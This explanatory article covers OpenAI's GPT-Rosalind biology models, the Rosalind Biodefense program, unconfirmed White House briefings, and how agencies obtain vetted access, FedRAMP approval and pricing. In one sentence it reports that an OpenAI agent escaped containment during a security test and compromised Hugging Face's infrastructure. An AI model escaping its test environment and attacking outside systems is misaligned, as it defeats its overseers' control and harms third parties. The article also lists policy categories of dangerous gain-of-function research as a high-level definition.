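# OpenAI's White House briefings on Rosalind Biodefense and federal agencies' access to GPT-Rosalind

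## What are GPT-Rosalind and Rosalind Biodefense?

GPT-Rosalind is a series of AI models for research in biology and drug discovery. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, released the first of them in April 2026 and lets only approved organisations use them. OpenAI launched the Rosalind Biodefense program on 29 May 2026 to sponsor access to GPT-Rosalind for outside developers who build tools against biological threats. The same day, it opened the model to selected U.S. government bodies and allied partners and told reporters that it had briefed the White House and several federal agencies.

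Biodefense means preventing, detecting and responding to biological threats, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. One example is a warning system that detects an unusual cluster of infections early enough for a health department to act. A medical countermeasure is a vaccine, drug, diagnostic or similar product for use against such a threat, such as an Ebola vaccine.

### What researchers do with the model

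GPT-Rosalind is a reasoning model, a language model that works through a problem in intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes it as a model for biology, drug discovery and translational medicine, which turns laboratory findings into treatments. Scientists can give it questions and data through ChatGPT, Codex (OpenAI's tool for writing and running code) or an API, which lets an organisation's own software call the model. It is named after Rosalind Franklin, the British chemist whose research helped reveal the structure of DNA.

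Yunyun Wang, OpenAI's product lead for life sciences, told reporters at the launch that the model should help with two obstacles, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI starts offering a biology-tuned LLM* (2026). One is that decades of genome sequencing and protein biochemistry have produced more data than any one researcher can take in, and the other is that biology has split into many highly specialised subfields. The commercial argument is that drug development is slow and better choices at the start benefit every later stage. OpenAI says a new drug in the United States takes roughly 10 to 15 years to get from choosing a biological target to regulatory approval.

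*GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, an OpenAI help page for customers, lists sequencing analysis, work on proteins, medicinal chemistry, literature synthesis, laboratory troubleshooting and experiment planning as tasks for the model. These everyday tasks are more modest than "drug discovery" may suggest, since much of the work is gathering existing evidence and deciding what to test next.

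A demonstration in OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*, from June 2026, follows one such investigation. A scientist has data from a liquid biopsy, a test that looks for fragments of tumour DNA in a patient's blood, and wants to find mutations that could inform treatment. The work goes like this:

1. A sequencing plugin (an add-on that connects the model to specialist software) turns the processed DNA records into an interactive notebook. The scientist can see which alterations recur, which appear only at low frequency and how samples change over time.
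2. The results point to KRAS G12C, a mutation that changes one building block, at position 12, of a protein involved in cancer.
3. A second plugin adds sourced material on that protein as a drug target, on the drugs that inhibit it and on how tumours become resistant to them.
4. The scientist inspects the altered position directly, compares it with related proteins and looks at the pocket where an inhibitor binds.
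5. The model proposes follow-up work, and an expert can review each step and each file behind it.

This is a vendor's demonstration, so it is good evidence of the intended use but not of how often the model gets such a case right. It also shows that any Codex user can install both plugins and run them with OpenAI's general models, but only approved customers can run them with GPT-Rosalind.

Axios' launch report, *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research*, said OpenAI intended GPT-Rosalind to synthesise evidence and generate hypotheses, with expert judgement and real-world validation still necessary. Axios also reported that only a few drugs discovered or designed by AI had reached clinical trials by then, and that no fully AI-discovered drug had passed phase 3, the large final trials that normally precede approval.

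### Why OpenAI restricts it

Much of biology is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge can serve protective or harmful ends. A researcher who asks which mutations would help a virus enter human cells may be trying to design a vaccine before the virus evolves them, but someone else could ask the same question in order to make such a virus. According to AI Directory's summary of an Ars Technica report, OpenAI limited access in April because it feared that the model might help someone make a virus more infectious. Axios noted that more than 100 outside scientists had also called for tighter controls on the sensitive biological data that developers use to train AI systems.

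OpenAI grades such dangers under the *Preparedness Framework*, its internal rules for models that could contribute to severe harm. When a model reaches High capability, OpenAI commits not to deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently minimised the risk. At Critical, the next level up, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, oversees the framework and recommends safeguards, so the ratings are OpenAI's assessments of its own models.

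The first model that OpenAI treated as High in biology was ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer, in July 2025. GPT-Rosalind belongs at the same level. In OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company reported that the second model in the series met the High threshold for biological and chemical risk and fell below Critical. (A system card is the document in which OpenAI sets out a model's test results and safeguards.)

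This rating cannot be the only reason OpenAI restricts GPT-Rosalind, because OpenAI also treats its general models as High in biology. It did so with GPT-5.5, from which it built the second GPT-Rosalind model, and again in July with all three models in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), yet it released those three for use at scale around the world. GPT-Rosalind is also not far ahead in raw ability. The June model beat GPT-5.5 by one to seven percentage points on three of OpenAI's own research tests, and OpenAI did not train it specifically on virology or on how to make biological threats.

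OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 not to refuse sophisticated biology queries, which GPT-5.5 may decline. It still trained the model to refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon. Many requests fall between these two kinds, and their wording does not reveal their purpose, so a general model's caution gets in the way of legitimate scientists. OpenAI therefore releases GPT-Rosalind only to organisations whose identity, purpose and internal controls it has reviewed. It calls this trusted access, and in the system card it describes trusted access as the model's "primary safeguard". Because that safeguard depends on who the user is, OpenAI could hardly offer the freer answers to everyone.

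### The models so far

OpenAI had released three numbered or named generations by December 2026.

| Date | Model | Status at release |
|---|---|---|
| 16 April 2026 | GPT-Rosalind | Research preview for qualified enterprise customers in the United States |
| 3 June 2026 | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | Research preview for approved organisations worldwide, including government partners |
| 30 October 2026 (date of the system card addendum) | GPT-Rosalind-6 | Follows the end of the research preview on 11 September |

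GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is GPT-5.5 with further training on life-sciences data. OpenAI considers the two models comparable outside biology. The June release combined the general model's skill in writing code and using software with better performance in medicinal chemistry and genomics, which makes a long, many-step analysis like the biopsy example practical. The third generation appears in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which was still the newest Rosalind entry among the recent updates on the company's *Deployment safety* page in late November.

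When OpenAI opened GPT-Rosalind to public bodies on 29 May, only the April model was out. Its successor arrived five days later. In September OpenAI promised that all eligible organisations would keep getting the latest Rosalind models. If that promise covers government users, an agency that gained access in the spring should have received two newer versions since then. Results from one version may not hold for the next.

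Other names in circulation do not clearly refer to further generations of the model. OpenAI now uses "Rosalind" alone as a brand for its life-sciences products, including Rosalind Workbench, a workspace that combines the model with scientific tools. In October the label "gpt-rosalind-discovery" appeared on the company's price page. *OpenAI全新生命科学模型曝光，或瞄准AI制药* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn), found no official explanation of the label. The label could refer to a separate model, a tuned version of an existing one or a different way of packaging the product.

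### The two steps of 29 May 2026

OpenAI's May announcement, *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, had two parts with separate application routes. The part called Rosalind Biodefense was for developers. Press reports often treat the whole announcement as one program for the government, which is understandable because the title mentions only Rosalind Biodefense.

Under Rosalind Biodefense, OpenAI sponsors access to GPT-Rosalind and gives launch support to approved developers. Universities, nonprofits, companies with a public mission and government-affiliated teams from any country can apply. OpenAI is looking for work on modelling how epidemics spread, early detection, screening, preparedness and non-pharmaceutical interventions, which are measures against disease other than drugs and vaccines. It wants tools that people will put into service, and faster research in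 general is not enough. The help it has in mind is still often with research: drawing together literature, designing protocols, building models, running simulations and reconciling data from different sources.

Fourth Eon Biosecurity, one of the first participants, develops screening for custom DNA orders. Laboratories routinely order DNA from companies that synthesise it, and somebody with bad intentions could order a dangerous sequence the same way. The usual protection is to compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins. That works less well against a novel design, which may do the same harm without resembling any known sequence. Fourth Eon's screening instead tries to work out what a sequence would do. Gary Abel, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, said in OpenAI's announcement that it was "excited to test" GPT-Rosalind in systems that analyse sequences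 and write detailed threat assessments. The trial had not yet begun, so it was not known whether the model would catch dangerous orders that existing screening misses, or how many harmless ones it would hold up.

OpenAI calls its approach "defensive acceleration", by which it means making sure that frontier AI capabilities "meaningfully advantage the people building society's defenses". It reasons that AI is becoming more capable in biology anyway, and that safeguards on the models can reduce misuse but do not by themselves produce better vaccines or earlier warnings. The company therefore proposes to give defenders strong tools and help them build protections before the next threat emerges.

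The argument depends on defenders getting help that attackers do not. A model that can help screen DNA orders also contains knowledge about what makes a sequence dangerous, and each additional organisation with access could include a careless or malicious user. OpenAI's case for wider access is therefore also a case for restriction, because without reliable vetting the model could speed up attackers' work as well as defenders'. The benefit also depends on slower steps. A screening company must turn the model's output into a service that DNA suppliers adopt, and a promising vaccine candidate still needs laboratory work, trials and manufacturing, none of which a language model can supply.

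The other step was for public institutions. OpenAI extended trusted access to "select U.S. government and allied partners" with approved missions in public health and biodefense. Their staff use GPT-Rosalind in their own work, for example to plan the response to an outbreak, improve diagnostics or develop medical countermeasures, and do not have to be building a product for others. OpenAI did not define "allied partners", and the organisations it discussed under this heading included the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international body that funds vaccine development and is not a government.

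The two steps overlap somewhat. A government-affiliated research team could apply as a developer, and OpenAI's current product page, *Rosalind*, describes Rosalind Biodefense as supporting "trusted developers and public-health teams", which makes the program sound broader than it did in May. In October, OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* announced another sponsored program, for academic laboratories whose work need not concern biodefense. But a company that joins Rosalind Biodefense is a private user of the model with a protective purpose, so its participation is not evidence that a federal agency has an account.

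## What is known about the White House and agency briefings?

Nearly everything public about the May briefings comes from OpenAI. The company said on 29 May 2026 that it had briefed the White House and several federal agencies. It did not say when, whom it met or what it told them, and nobody in the White House, the agencies or Congress appears to have confirmed the meetings publicly. The claim is still plausible because OpenAI had briefed the administration on biology in 2025 and, in April 2026, held a round of cybersecurity briefings about which much more is known.

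### Where the claim comes from

OpenAI shared its announcement first with Axios, where Maria Curi reported it. The security news site OODA Loop summarised her story in *OpenAI launches biodefense program*, writing that OpenAI "says it has briefed the White House".

A slightly fuller version appeared the same day in the trade magazine R&D World. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*, wrote that OpenAI had briefed the White House and several agencies "on the approach" and was moving to onboard federal agencies that focus on public health. OpenAI told him this on background, which limits how a reporter may name the source, so readers know which company made the statement but not which person. Buntz did not quote OpenAI directly, so its exact wording is unknown. His article and the Axios story count as one piece of evidence, since both depend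 on OpenAI's word.

OpenAI made the claim about the briefings only to reporters, never in a document of its own. Its announcement did not mention the White House, though it named other public bodies with which OpenAI had worked on biosecurity: the U.S. Center for AI Standards and Innovation, its British counterpart the AI Security Institute, and Los Alamos National Laboratory. *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), the OpenAI action plan that followed in June, does not mention any briefings. It is not unusual for a company to leave private meetings out of a public post, and mentioning the White House might have looked like a claim of endorsement.

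Some later versions of the story are firmer than the originals. Miami Herald's *OpenAI's new AI offers defense against biological threats*, a piece from the financial site TheStreet dated 3 June, presented the briefings as fact and placed them "before the rollout". TelecomLive's *OpenAI says it has briefed White House on new AI model* said OpenAI had "officially briefed" the government. Neither outlet cited a new source for this, and "officially" has no visible basis. "Before the rollout" is a fair inference about the program, because OpenAI was already describing the briefings in the past tense on launch day, but it would be a poor one about GPT-Rosalind itself, which companies had been using since April.

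### A possible second source

The closest thing to corroboration is a Washington Post story that The Philadelphia Inquirer ran in August, *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026). It described "a recent string of briefings on biological risks" involving OpenAI, the White House and half a dozen agencies. Its source was one person familiar with the meetings, who asked for anonymity because the meetings were private.

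Half a dozen agencies is consistent with OpenAI's "several", but it is less clear that these were the same meetings. In mid-August, "recent" could mean July as easily as May, and the person spoke of biological risks in general, while OpenAI spoke of its approach to access. The person may also work for OpenAI, in which case the account would not be independent. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* repeated the point under a heading that presents it as fact, but relied on the same anonymous person.

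In response to the Post's questions, a White House official called the administration's commitment to AI and biological safety "clear and ongoing" and pointed to its 2025 AI Action Plan. The official did not mention any meeting with OpenAI in the published remarks. An OpenAI spokesperson welcomed the administration's "partnership" but gave no details either.

The White House sometimes confirms such briefings. After an OpenAI agent escaped containment during a security test and compromised the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face, a White House official said that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, had been briefed on OpenAI's disclosure, according to a news report on Democratic Congressman Ted Lieu's official website. But an escaped agent is much bigger news than a biodefense program, and reporters may never have asked the White House about the May meetings.

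### What remains unknown

The reports give a date for the announcement but not for the briefings, which could have taken place the day before or over several weeks. No list of the agencies is public, and neither are any slides, agendas or minutes. It is not known whether officials saw a demonstration of GPT-Rosalind, saw its safety test results or only heard a description of the plan.

It would help to know who attended for the White House, because it had lost much of its expertise in this field. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, as many as 30 people there worked on biological security at the end of President Biden's term. That team shrank quickly under President Trump, and at times nobody worked on the subject full-time. Former officials described a changing handful of replacements, including a junior fellow without a security clearance, a part-timer from the research organisation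 RAND and two CIA employees with little background in biosecurity. The White House pandemic office had lost its entire staff and was revived only as Ebola spread in Africa in the spring.

"The White House" could therefore mean a specialist in the revived pandemic office, a science adviser, a national security official or a political aide. A specialist could have asked how OpenAI would detect a user working towards a weapon and judged the answer, which a political aide probably could not have done. Whether the meeting counts as scrutiny or as little more than a courtesy depends on who was briefed.

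### What "briefed" implies

If OpenAI's statement is accurate, its staff gave officials some information about the program, but the officials may not have asked for the information, tested the model, supported the plan or had any power to stop it. OpenAI has not said that it sought approval. There was also no new federal review to pass, because Trump had postponed an executive order on reviewing powerful models a little over a week earlier.

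In June, Combs (2026) reported in *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* that OpenAI had agreed to give the government a preview of its latest models. A preview can let officials examine a model and object to its release while the company can still change its plans, whereas a briefing may only tell them what the company has already decided.

OpenAI said it was "moving to onboard" public-health agencies, but it did not say that any had finished the process. Onboarding covers everything between an agency's first interest and its staff using the model, including review, an agreement, security approval and accounts. OpenAI's description would fit the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or the National Institutes of Health, but it named neither. Eleven weeks later, the Post still described OpenAI as "aiming to provide officials with access" to Rosalind. That wording may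 be loose, or onboarding may have been slow.

### The cyber briefings of April 2026

OpenAI had recently taken another restricted model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to the government. This cybersecurity model is also dual-use, because it can find software flaws for attackers as well as defenders. OpenAI therefore released one version widely with strong safeguards and reserved a more permissive version for vetted defenders through a program called Trusted Access for Cyber.

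About a week after the release, OpenAI demonstrated the model in Washington to roughly 50 cyber defence practitioners from across the federal government. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* reported that most oversaw day-to-day security tasks and some came from national security agencies. These were potential users of the model. A person familiar with the process told Axios that government applicants had to pass the same vetting as commercial customers.

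That week OpenAI also began briefing the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing partnership of the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The briefings were meant to get members vetted and signed up. The company was working with U.S. state governments on access too.

Congress heard about the cyber models separately. In Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*, a House Homeland Security Committee aide confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had each given the committee's staff a classified briefing. The aide said the briefings covered recent models, their implications for critical infrastructure security, and a White House memo that accused China of copying American models on an industrial scale. OpenAI said it had also briefed several other House and Senate committees that week, as well as the White House.

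| | Cyber briefings, April 2026 | Biodefense briefings, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | About 50 federal practitioners; House committee staff; Five Eyes members | The White House and "several" agencies, none named |
| Content | Live demonstration for practitioners; threats to infrastructure for House staff | "The approach" |
| Timing | Demonstration about a week after the model's release | By 29 May, six weeks after the first GPT-Rosalind release |
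| Vetting of government applicants | Same as for commercial customers | Separate government route |
| Named confirmation from outside OpenAI | None; an unnamed committee aide confirmed the House briefing | None |

The April events make the May briefings more plausible. They also suggest a purpose, because in both cases OpenAI told officials about a restricted model while trying to recruit agencies as users. But even in April, only OpenAI's statement confirmed the White House briefing, as the committee aide spoke only about the committee.

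The details are harder to infer. OpenAI announced a separate Government Trusted Access route for its life-sciences models, so the rule of identical vetting may not apply to them. Its offer to "allied partners" in May does not show that it briefed the Five Eyes on biology, and no public evidence shows that it briefed Congress on Rosalind Biodefense. Nobody has reported a demonstration for 50 public-health scientists, though one would have been a natural step.

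Agencies can also judge a model's results more easily in cybersecurity than in biodefense. A security team can run a model on its own systems and check whether a reported flaw is real, while a vaccine design may take months of laboratory work to check. A health agency would therefore learn less than a cyber agency from a successful demonstration about whether the tool is worth adopting.

### Why OpenAI might brief the government first

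OpenAI has not explained why it held the May briefings. It may have wanted to warn officials, coordinate with them, win customers, shape policy, or any combination of these.

There is good evidence that OpenAI has used earlier meetings to warn the government. In the summer of 2025, its researchers concluded that its models were close to High capability in biology. OpenAI briefed the Trump administration and in July hosted more than 50 government experts at its San Francisco headquarters. In June, it had also warned publicly that its next generation of models could increase the risk of biological weapons, even in the hands of people with little scientific training. Early warning gives a government time to strengthen its defences. The Post's anonymous source said the 2026 meetings were also about risks.

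The 2025 summit was also about cooperation, since its subject was how OpenAI's systems could serve biological defence. OpenAI depends on others for much of that defence, and in its June action plan it asked governments to identify the most important threats, provide secure testing sites and connect AI tools to existing health programs. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, had similarly told officials at the April cyber event that the company hoped to work with departments on the most crucial uses and to build channels for sharing threat intelligence.

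Officials also had reasons to want such contact. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported in July that the White House science office would convene an interagency group to follow developments at the intersection of AI and biology. Such a group would need information from the companies that build the models, but the plan became public after the May briefings, so it cannot show what prompted them.

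The sales motive is visible in OpenAI's statement, which paired the briefings with a plan to onboard agencies. The Five Eyes briefings were also meant to sign up users. In the action plan, OpenAI asked governments to modernise procurement and to help turn successful pilots into lasting capability. Either change would make it easier for an AI supplier to win long-term work. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, described technology companies in August as pitching ideas to keep federal contracts flowing, though he was describing wider talks on AI safety.

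TheStreet reported that government partners would get GPT-Rosalind free, but OpenAI's announcement promised sponsored access only to developers and did not mention a price for agencies. Free access would not rule out a sales motive, since an agency that has built its work around a model is a likely future customer.

The evidence that OpenAI wanted to influence policy is more circumstantial. At the April event, Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, argued that tiered release would let more organisations, such as local water utilities, use advanced tools. Anthropic had just been more restrictive, offering its Mythos Preview model to only about 40 companies and organisations. Officials who came to see a product therefore also heard a case for OpenAI's release policy over Anthropic's.

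OpenAI presented Rosalind Biodefense, which follows much the same policy, while federal rules for such access were unsettled. Buntz concluded that the company was "setting its own terms" for early government access in biology. If agencies get used to those terms, officials may later treat them as the starting point for formal rules. That would benefit OpenAI whether or not the company planned it, but no report shows that OpenAI asked for a policy change at the May briefings.

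## How does a government body get access to GPT-Rosalind?

A government body applies to OpenAI, which reviews the body's mission, its planned use and its ability to control who uses the model. If OpenAI approves, the body accepts the terms and opens accounts for selected staff. A federal agency must also follow its own security and purchasing rules, which may be harder. In late November 2026, OpenAI's life-science models were still not available in the version of its service that has a federal security authorisation.

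OpenAI has published its review criteria. The government application form, the agreement and the usual waiting time are not public.

### Application and review

Government partners can apply through a dedicated link in OpenAI's May announcement. OpenAI's current product page also has a separate entry for government and public-health teams, which can request "reviewed access" for research, preparedness and resilience work.

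In the GPT-Rosalind-5.5 system card, OpenAI listed what it looks for in every applicant:

- a legitimate mission in the life sciences or a related field
- a credible use for the model
- appropriate governance of the research and of daily operations
- the ability to control access to the model safely

Applicants outside government also go through business verification and compliance screening. These checks should catch fraudulent or hard-to-trace applicants, which are rarely a concern with a national health agency. But someone could impersonate an official, and OpenAI does not explain how it confirms that an applicant represents the agency.

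OpenAI reserves the government route for "select" bodies with approved uses in biosecurity, biosafety, public-health preparedness and biodefense, whereas a drug company can request GPT-Rosalind for any legitimate research with a clear public benefit. A federal cancer institute would not obviously qualify for the government route, and it is unclear whether it could apply as an ordinary research organisation instead.

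OpenAI describes the procedure in detail only for institutions that have its Enterprise or Business agreements. On its help page, OpenAI gives these steps:

1. Someone with authority to represent the institution signs in, selects the institution and completes its verification.
2. The applicant describes the research and the intended use, and reviews the options for handling data.
3. OpenAI carries out its reviews.
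4. A verified owner or administrator of the institution's account accepts the terms, acknowledges the price and authorises activation.
5. The institution gives approved users permission to select the model.

Agencies probably follow a similar process, but OpenAI has not confirmed this. An applicant may not need an Enterprise account. Since June, OpenAI has offered a workspace that it manages to qualified organisations without an Enterprise account.

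Approval now comes in two tiers. The Discovery tier is for everyday scientific work, such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments. It runs on GPT-Rosalind-5.5 with extra safeguards and stricter monitoring. The Research tier is for "frontier biological work" and is the only one that includes GPT-Rosalind-6, which OpenAI sells as GPT-6 Rosalind Research. Moving from Discovery to Research requires another review. The Discovery tier probably explains the "gpt-rosalind-discovery" label that puzzled Wallstreetcn in October.

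The tiers also weaken OpenAI's September promise of the latest models. OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind-6 only to "a limited set" of approved Research organisations, so an agency with Discovery approval would still use the June model. OpenAI has not said which tier its government partners receive.

### Conditions after approval

Within an approved organisation, only authorised users with a legitimate need may use the model. OpenAI requires least-privilege access, meaning each person gets no more access than their job demands. The organisation must also train new users, guard against misuse by its own staff and close accounts that people no longer need.

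OpenAI monitors use after approval, watching for misuse, lapses in access control, and significant changes in the approved use or the group of users. It can respond by asking for information, requiring the customer to fix a security problem, or narrowing or revoking the customer's access. An agency that wants to move from tracking outbreaks to designing vaccines will therefore probably need to ask for approval again.

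### Government Trusted Access

In the June action plan, OpenAI said Government Trusted Access would focus on bounded mission work, authorised users, strong data protections, and expert review of scientific outputs the model helps produce.

OpenAI says it prefers projects that are "bounded enough to evaluate", which seems to mean that they have a defined task and an end point at which someone can judge the results. It suggests trying the model in preparedness exercises and tabletop scenarios, where officials talk through an imagined emergency. A request for access for all of an agency's scientists, with no particular task in mind, would fit this preference poorly.

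Expert review matters because the model often fails at difficult work. OpenAI reported that the June model had an accuracy of 21.6 percent on GeneBench, the company's test of long analyses in genomics and quantitative biology. The test is meant to be hard, and the model should do better on routine tasks. Still, a health department could not responsibly issue an outbreak alert based on such an analysis until a specialist had checked it.

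The action plan does not define "strong data protections". Under its standard enterprise terms, OpenAI does not train its models on customers' data by default. But approval for GPT-Rosalind does not automatically turn on Zero Data Retention, which stops OpenAI from storing a customer's prompts and answers. An agency that wants this protection for patient records would have to arrange it separately.

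Across its announcement, system card and action plan, OpenAI names these uses for government partners:

- early warning and detection of outbreaks
- preparedness and response planning
- development of diagnostics
- development of medical countermeasures
- assessment of biological threats
- biosafety and biosecurity, which cover the prevention of laboratory accidents and of theft or misuse of dangerous material

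Threat assessment was not in the May list of government uses but appeared in June. It is probably the most clearly dual-use item on the list.

### The ban on dangerous gain-of-function research

OpenAI's approved uses exclude designing, planning, optimising, conducting or troubleshooting dangerous gain-of-function research, as defined in Executive Order 14292 or any later U.S. government framework. The condition appears in a footnote to the action plan.

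Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger property. Much of this research is harmless, such as altering a bacterium so that it makes insulin. President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, on 5 May 2025 to restrict the dangerous kind. The order required agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in countries of concern, including China and Iran, and in other countries without adequate oversight. It also required them to suspend such federally funded research in the United States until the White House wrote a new policy.

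The order defines dangerous gain-of-function research as research on an infectious agent or toxin that could cause disease by making it more harmful or more transmissible. The work must be capable of significant consequences for society, and it must seek or achieve at least one of these results:

- making the agent or toxin more harmful
- weakening a useful immune response or the protection from a vaccine
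- making the agent resist drugs or other treatments, or escape detection
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which species or tissues it can infect
- making people more susceptible to it
- creating or rebuilding an agent that has been extinct or eradicated, such as smallpox

The order governs research and its funding and does not regulate AI models. OpenAI uses the order's definition in its own terms, so an agency could lose access for work that the government had permitted under an exception. OpenAI's limit can also change when the government's definition does. The White House had a new policy on high-risk life-sciences research by July 2026, which may count as a successor framework.

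The ban mostly doesn't apply to outbreak detection. A team can compare virus samples from several hospitals and find that a mutation is spreading without changing the virus. If the team then asked the model to plan an experiment combining several such mutations to see whether the virus spread faster, the request would probably violate the ban.

Countermeasure work is harder to classify. Scientists sometimes adapt a human virus to infect mice so that they can test a vaccine on them. Changing the species a virus can infect is on the list, but the ban applies only if the work could have significant consequences for society. OpenAI does not say whether it would accept the agency's own biosafety decision on that point or make a separate one.

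### Security approval and purchasing

OpenAI reviews whether a user can be trusted with the model, and a federal agency must separately decide whether to trust the service with government information.

Under FedRAMP, a cloud provider submits evidence of its service's security, and any agency can reuse the resulting assessment instead of starting from scratch. The Moderate level is for information whose loss or exposure could cause serious harm, and the stricter High level is for cases where the harm could be severe or catastrophic. OpenAI has held a Moderate authorisation for ChatGPT Enterprise and its API since April 2026.

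Before an agency's staff can use a FedRAMP-authorised service, a senior official at the agency must grant an authority to operate, which is a formal decision to accept the risk of running a particular system with particular information. In *OpenAI available at FedRAMP Moderate*, OpenAI (2026) said that use of its products remained subject to each agency's "policies and authorization decisions". The official can consult OpenAI's security package to see which features the assessment covered and which protections the agency must supply. One agency may accept the service for published research but not for patient records, and another may refuse it altogether.

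The agency then needs a contract. It can buy directly from OpenAI, through the reseller Carahsoft, or by another route its purchasing rules allow. It still needs to pass OpenAI's biological review, because a subscription alone does not include GPT-Rosalind.

### Does the federal authorisation cover GPT-Rosalind?

Government bodies probably can't get access to GPT-Rosalind through OpenAI's FedRAMP-authorised service yet. In late November, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* listed the company's main GPT models and its Daybreak cybersecurity models as available in that service, but listed life-science models among those "not yet available".

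OpenAI's price list suggests otherwise. The November version of *Flagship models* gives a rate for GPT-Rosalind-6 on FedRAMP endpoints, the separate connections that government customers use. OpenAI may have set the price before launching the service, or opened it to a few customers first. The help page is better evidence because it appears to be slightly newer and directly addresses which models a customer can use.

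Government bodies cannot get GPT-Rosalind through Bedrock, Amazon's platform for running AI models, because OpenAI does not offer it there. The OpenAI GPT models that are on Bedrock have FedRAMP High approval in Amazon's U.S. government cloud, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

Adding GPT-Rosalind to OpenAI's own authorised service may not take long. Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026) reported in August that federal agencies had received the GPT-5.6 models under OpenAI's existing authorisation. The service also includes the Daybreak models, which are specialised and restricted like GPT-Rosalind, so access restrictions evidently don't prevent a model from being included. OpenAI has not explained why it left out the life-science models.

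Until they are in, a federal agency has a few options:

- **Authorise the commercial version itself.** An agency can assess a cloud service that lacks FedRAMP authorisation, but this takes more work and leaves it with more of the risk. It might allow only public data.
- **Use a general model.** The authorised service already has OpenAI's main models, and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 was only slightly better than GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's research tests. The agency would meet more refusals on sensitive biology. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* lets selected institutions get more detailed answers from less restricted versions of its services, though OpenAI does not say whether this works inside the FedRAMP version.
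- **Wait.**

FedRAMP is a federal program, so state health departments and foreign governments follow their own rules and might adopt the model sooner. The missing authorisation could help explain why OpenAI was still "aiming" to provide federal agencies with access in August, but no agency or OpenAI official has publicly given that reason.

### Is access free for government?

OpenAI has not promised to sponsor access for government bodies. Its May offer of sponsorship was only for developers, and OpenAI kept that distinction in the closing invitation, where it asked readers either to request access or to apply for sponsorship to build something new.

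OpenAI's offer covers a government laboratory only if the laboratory wins sponsorship as a developer. Some reports nevertheless described government access as free. TheStreet's story did so, and the blog post *OpenAI Opens Free Access to GPT-Rosalind Biodefense Model* (2026) said OpenAI would cover all usage costs for verified government laboratories.

The reports may also reflect the terms of the research preview. Particle.news' summary of the April launch, *OpenAI Debuts GPT-Rosalind, a Biology Model for Early-Stage Research*, said that approved customers could use the model without spending credits. If OpenAI gave government partners the same terms as drug companies, neither group paid for usage in the first months.

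That period has ended. On 11 September, OpenAI took GPT-Rosalind out of preview and made it available to eligible organisations worldwide, with published prices from 5 October. Organisations still need approval. The prices are per million tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model reads and writes:

| Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind-5.5, from 5 October | $5 | $25 |
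| GPT-Rosalind-6, apparently the earlier price | $15 | $75 |
| GPT-Rosalind-6, November price list | $10 | $50 |
| GPT-Rosalind-6 on FedRAMP endpoints, November price list | $11 | $55 |

The first row comes from a price list in which OpenAI called the model "gpt-rosalind-research", and the second comes from what seems to be an older copy of OpenAI's *Flagship models*. The lower November price may be temporary. OpenAI calls the GPT-Rosalind-6 price promotional on its ChatGPT Enterprise rate card and guarantees it only through 31 December 2026.

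At these rates, an analysis that reads two million tokens and writes 200,000 costs $15 with GPT-Rosalind-5.5 and $30 with GPT-Rosalind-6. On a FedRAMP endpoint, GPT-Rosalind-6 would cost $33. A hundred such analyses a month would cost at most $3,300, which is small compared with the salaries of the scientists who have to check them. Price is therefore unlikely to keep an agency from using the model.

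Government customers may get a discount. In September, OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* announced an agreement with the General Services Administration, the federal government's central purchasing agency, that removes licence fees and halves usage charges for eligible governments. It is unclear whether the discount applies to GPT-Rosalind.

### A hypothetical application

In this invented example, an eight-person team at a federal public-health agency looks for unusual pathogens in wastewater and hospital samples. The team wants to use GPT-Rosalind to write analysis code, compare suspicious sequences with published research and draft explanations for epidemiologists. The order of the steps for getting access could differ in practice.

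1. **Request.** The team leader uses the link for government partners and describes the project as early warning, which is on OpenAI's list of uses. *Undocumented:* the questions on the form and who must sign it.
2. **OpenAI's review.** The agency explains who supervises the work, which tasks the model will do and how it will control accounts. It confirms that nobody will use the model to plan experiments that make a virus more dangerous. The tasks look like Discovery work. *Undocumented:* how OpenAI weighs the answers, how long it takes and whether the tiers apply to government users.
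3. **Agreement.** In the standard procedure, an account owner would now accept the terms and the price. *Undocumented:* the terms for government bodies, including any notice that OpenAI must give before it withdraws access.
4. **Authority to operate.** The agency's security official finds that the FedRAMP service does not include the model. The official could refuse, but in this case authorises the commercial version for a six-month trial with public sequence data only. The hospital samples stay out, so the trial covers less than the team wanted.
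5. **Purchase.** The agency buys through Carahsoft and sets a monthly spending limit. *Undocumented:* whether the government discount applies.
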